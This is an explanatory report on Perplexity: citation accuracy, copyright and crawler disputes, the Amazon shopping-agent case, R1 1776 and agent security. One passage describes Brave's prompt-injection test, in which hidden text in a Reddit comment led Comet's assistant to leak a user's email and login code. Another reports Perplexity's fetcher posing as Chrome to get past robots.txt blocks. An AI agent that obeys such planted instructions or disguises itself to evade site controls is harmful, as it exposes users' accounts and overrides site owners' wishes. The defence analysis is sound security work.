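Perplexity fetches documents for a user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer that cites them. For example, a user might ask whether Facebook shut down a chatbot in 2017 because it had invented its own language. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general process.

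The system first searches for pages on the subject. Outlets copied the false version of this story from one another, so a search might return five articles that agree only for that reason. Some pages may also be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checks for this in the pages that Perplexity and three other engines cite. Of the 2,848 answers collected from the four engines, 8.8% had no citations in the text.

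The search engine then ranks the results. A headline about Facebook's robots being shut down matches the question almost word for word, so it may rank above a correction that matches less closely. Yarats told Unusual Ventures that Perplexity needs fewer hand-made ranking rules than Google because a language model can sort through the results. This saves work, but Perplexity then relies more on the model to sort them correctly.

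The system then selects passages, because processing whole pages would be slow and expensive. It could pick The Independent's headline and miss the later amendment to the article, so the extract would mislead even though the full page would be a fair source.

A language model now writes the answer from the question and the passages. It can misread the passages, add a detail from its training data, or accept a false assumption in the question. It can also rely too heavily on a bad passage. Venkit and colleagues cite research in which models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the retrieved text more than 60% of the time. Yarats has said Perplexity trains its models to decline to answer when the sources offer no support.

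Finally, the system attaches citations. It might correctly write that there was no panic at Facebook, but cite the 2017 paper by Lewis, Yarats and their colleagues, which came out before the rumour and doesn't mention it. A reader who sees the right authors and year may not check whether the paper supports the sentence.

A citation can also be accurate when the answer is false. If the system repeats IBTimes UK's story and links to it, the source supports the sentence.

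### Measurements of accuracy

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools and split each answer into single statements. They defined citation accuracy as

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to, so an answer with four supporting citations out of seven scores 57%. In data from August 2025, the ordinary search modes of Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft's Copilot scored between 40% and 68%. Perplexity's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a longer report, scored 58%, meaning about two in five of its citations did not support the statements they were attached to.

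They also report that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research answers had no support in any listed source. This is hard to reconcile with the 58%. An average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate by their measure. Only about seven statements counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, just one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that did not address the question. The paper does not explain how the 97.5% fits with the 58%.

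GPT-5, a language model, judged whether the citations supported the claims. Its verdicts correlated moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators on 100 checks. In a separate experiment, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers agreed with an AI judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim. Such scores can show that faulty citations were common, but small differences between products mean little. The study's researchers work at Salesforce and Microsoft, which makes one of the products they tested.

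Human judges also found many faults. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union coordinated and the BBC led, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, affected 31%, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, so Perplexity's rate was below 38%. If all four gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The rates of significant problems cover missing context and confusion of opinion with fact as well as citations. The BBC is one of several publishers that have accused Perplexity of infringing their copyright.

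## Perplexity's disputes, open models and agents, and Yarats on risk, 2024 to 2026

The BBC's copyright complaint concerns Perplexity obtaining copies of news stories, which it has to do before it can write answers from them or cite them. Publishers and website owners have challenged how it gets these copies, and Perplexity has often replied that the user is responsible for the request.

### Crawlers and user requests

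Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay out of some or all of a site. Nothing enforces the request, so it works only if the programs identify themselves and comply. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published a test of whether Perplexity complied with such requests. Its staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file barring all automated programs, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their content.

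Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests came from a program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used internet addresses outside the ranges Perplexity publishes. In a similar test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised requests.

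Perplexity replied that fetching a page when a user asks about it is different from crawling the web to build an index. It also accused Cloudflare of blaming it for millions of daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

A mistake about BrowserBase could explain the volume of traffic, but not the answers about the hidden domains. The argument about user requests does explain those answers, since Cloudflare's staff had asked about the sites. It is debatable whether robots.txt should apply to a program that fetches one page for one person, but that argument doesn't explain why such a program would pose as Chrome. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and charging them for access, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

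Perplexity may also get pages from other companies. Reddit has sued SerpApi, accusing it of illegally scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity. In summer 2026 a Manhattan judge let most of the suit go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

### The Dow Jones suit

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and NYP Holdings, the parent company of the New York Post, sued Perplexity in October 2024. In their complaint, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2024), they allege that Perplexity copies their articles on a huge scale into the index it uses to write answers, and argue that this copying is illegal whatever the answers look like.

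The publishers also allege that some of Perplexity's answers reproduce articles word for word, and that others summarise them closely enough to replace a visit to the newspaper's site. Traditional search engines also copy pages, but they send readers on to publishers, who earn money from subscriptions and advertising, whereas Perplexity had invited its users to "Skip the Links". The publishers add a trademark claim because Perplexity has sometimes attributed invented stories to their newspapers. They say this damages names that depend on a reputation for accuracy.

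The publishers originally wrote in their complaint that Perplexity "did not bother to respond" to a July 2024 letter that raised the legal issues and offered to discuss a licence. They later corrected this by amending the complaint to include an emailed reply, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

In *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to move the case to California or to remove ten of the works from it. Perplexity then accused the publishers of "entrapment" in a letter described in *Perplexity claims News Corp tried to ‘entrap’ chatbot to make copyright case* (Tobitt, 2026). Perplexity said they had put hundreds of questions to its search tool and at one point pressed "retry" more than 50 times, but submitted only four exchanges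 with their claim. In one exchange that Perplexity quoted, the tool summarised a Wall Street Journal article but refused to retype its first two paragraphs. The publishers declined to hand over most of their questions, arguing that the law protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

If Perplexity's account is right, word-for-word copying was hard to produce, which would weaken the claim that its answers often contain it. But the account does not address the copying of articles into the index, and the quoted exchange includes the kind of summary the publishers call a substitute for their work. Perplexity's best answer on summaries came from its spokesman Jesse Dwyer when CNN also sued: "You can't copyright facts." Copyright does protect the way a journalist expresses the news, so the strength of that answer depends largely on how closely a summary follows the original.

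Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* also describes Perplexity's defence against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. The company argued that the newspapers had alleged no supporting facts for 3,234 of the 3,240 works in their suits, and it attributed any infringement to the users who typed the prompts.

In July 2026, Failla gave the publishers in the Dow Jones case access to the personal Gmail correspondence of Yarats and his co-founder Johnny Ho. MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026) reports that she cited evidence that the two had used these accounts for company business, and their apparent difficulty remembering it. The two sides had until 19 October to finish exchanging expert evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19,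 2026* (2026). As of December 2026, there is no known ruling on whether Perplexity infringed copyright.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

The court decided the latest round of Amazon's case against Perplexity on the question of who is acting, the user or Perplexity. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet runs on the user's computer like any other browser, but has an optional assistant that can carry out tasks, including shopping on Amazon. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

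Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, Retail Insight Network reported.

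Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws, and Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity compared the assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

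On 4 August 2026 three appeal judges lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026) quotes their reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". Only a person can break the law on access, and the judges held that the person accessing Amazon was the user. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, and the judges did not count this as entering Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged them to reject that reading.

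In their narrow ruling, the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that Amazon could try to sue users instead. He also thought that a software company might become responsible if it helped its users enough, but that nobody yet knew how much help that would take.

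Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

By 21 September Amazon had returned to the district court with an amended complaint. It now alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the Ninth Circuit, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The appeal judges had limited their ruling to the facts before them, so new evidence about what the servers do could lead to a different result. No decision on the amended complaint is known as of December 2026.

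### R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The original model tended to refuse questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or to answer with official slogans. Perplexity's example was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek-R1 repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, while the retrained model discussed supply chains and the risk to Nvidia's business.

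To make the training data, human experts listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity then built a classifier to find user questions on these topics, keeping only those from people who had agreed to let the company train on them. This produced about 40,000 prompts in several languages. The company paired them with answers it considered factual, including written reasoning, and trained the model to imitate those answers. FAIR had used the same basic method, supervised learning, to teach its bargaining bots English.

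Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and had people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive. It reported that the model answered the sensitive questions and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity also chose the topics and defined censorship, so the result mainly shows that the training did what the company intended.

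An outside test in 2025 partly supported the result. For *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Can Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They applied it to a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found that the model resisted censorship at full precision. When they stored its parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory, the model again gave answers in line with the Chinese government's position. This suggests that retraining had not fully removed the old behaviour, at least in the smaller model.

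Critics can fairly object that Perplexity replaced one set of editorial choices with another. It decided which topics counted as censored and what a factual answer would be, and it named the model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Its test concerned Chinese censorship, so it could not show whether the model had picked up an American slant or avoided subjects that are sensitive elsewhere. The two models still aren't equivalent, because readers can check and dispute an answer that gives reasons more easily than a refusal. Perplexity also published the weights, which let outsiders such as Rager and colleagues look for faults.

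Perplexity's later open-weights releases have been more specialised. They include BrowseSafe, which scans web pages for malicious instructions, and pplx-embed, a family of models that turn text into lists of numbers for search.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

BrowseSafe addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page or document and a browser agent mistakes it for instructions from its user. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet was open to such attacks. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed the page's text to its language model without clearly separating it from the user's request. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment, and Comet followed them, disclosing the user's email address and a one-time login code. Perplexity made changes, but Brave wrote that they had not completely fixed the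 problem.

An ordinary chatbot that fell for the same trick might only write a bad summary, but Comet's assistant can act in accounts where the user is already logged in. The Ninth Circuit treated the assistant's visits to Amazon as the user's own, and a successful injection lets a stranger use that same access.

In March 2026 Perplexity sent recommendations on agent security to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yarats was not among the four authors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that agents are vulnerable because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas conventional software tries to keep them separate. Developers can label some of the text as more authoritative and train the model to respect the labels, but this is only a learned tendency, which a well-written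 attack may override.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, including a detector that checks text for attacks before it reaches the model. Some detectors measure the text's perplexity, the same quantity FAIR used to check its bots' English. This can catch strange strings of characters, but a malicious instruction in plain English may look normal.

Detectors also produce false alarms, and these are a serious problem when attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are real is

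real alarms ÷ all alarms = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of pages that contain an attack, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless pages it flags by mistake. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. An agent that discarded every flagged page would lose a lot of useful material.

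Another layer limits what the agent can do after an attack gets through. In CaMeL, which Li and colleagues use as an example, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while a second model reads emails and web pages but cannot change the plan. This design works well when the steps are known in advance, but it is harder to apply when the agent must choose its next step based on what it finds.

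Li and colleagues most firmly recommend a last layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the language model produces. It might allow only certain tools, or limit how many payments or deletions an agent can make. An attacker could still make a shopping agent with a fixed spending limit buy the wrong thing, but could not make it empty the user's account. They also warn against asking the user to approve everything, since people who see too many requests stop reading them. They suggest asking only when the estimated risk exceeds a level the user has set.

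Several agents working together create further risks. An agent with few permissions may get a more privileged one to do something it could not do itself, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which agent was responsible. Li and colleagues want NIST to develop guidance on how agents delegate tasks and permissions. They also call for tests in which attackers adapt to each defence, because a system that blocks known attacks may fail against new ones. They do not report how often attacks succeed against Comet itself, so their paper is better evidence of what Perplexity considers good practice than of how safe its browser is.

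### How people use Comet

Yarats co-wrote *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people do with Comet's assistant. It drew on hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions and sorted the requests into 90 tasks, ten of which accounted for 55% of requests. Productivity and workflow, together with learning and research, made up 57%, and the two largest subtopics, courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%.

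People were more likely to take up the assistant or use it actively if they had adopted Comet early, lived in richer and better-educated countries, or worked in digital and knowledge-based jobs. Users tended to stick to the same kinds of task in the short term, but over time they moved towards more intellectually demanding subjects. These figures show what Perplexity's customers asked the assistant to do but not how often it succeeded, and early users of one company's browser may differ from later users of agents in general.

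*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Yarats, also looked at results. It compared Perplexity's ordinary search with Computer, the company's agent for longer tasks, using sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search. The team estimated that, compared with a person using search alone, Computer cut the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36 and the cost by 94%. Users also expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per request with Computer.

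Matching the opening requests makes the comparison fairer, but people who choose an agent may still want something different from people who choose search. The savings are also estimates by a company that sells both products. Even so, a person who leaves an agent alone for 26 minutes has fewer chances to notice that it has followed a stranger's instructions, so the fixed limits Li and colleagues recommend matter more.

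### Yarats's own remarks

Yarats has spoken mostly about how to build a search engine. He has said that Perplexity trains its models to decline unsupported questions, but in the citation tests of 2025 the product often fell short of that aim. Perplexity also relies on a language model to sort search results, which he presented as an advantage over Google in his 2024 interview with Unusual Ventures. This creates a security risk, because the model has to process text that strangers wrote, including any instructions hidden in it.

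When Yarats defended starting with OpenAI's models, he was discussing when a company should build its own, so we can't tell from this whether he thinks powerful models should have open weights. Perplexity argued for R1 1776 in a company statement, and Dwyer also spoke for the company on copyright, so neither position can be attributed to Yarats personally.

The closest Yarats's published work comes to a warning about AI is the sentence in *URLB* about agents trained without a task reward. That sentence concerns only that training method, and he shares authorship of it with his co-authors. He has no known public position on catastrophic risk from AI, on how to align more capable systems with human intentions, or on whether governments should regulate them. His silence does not show whether he dismisses these risks or worries about them.
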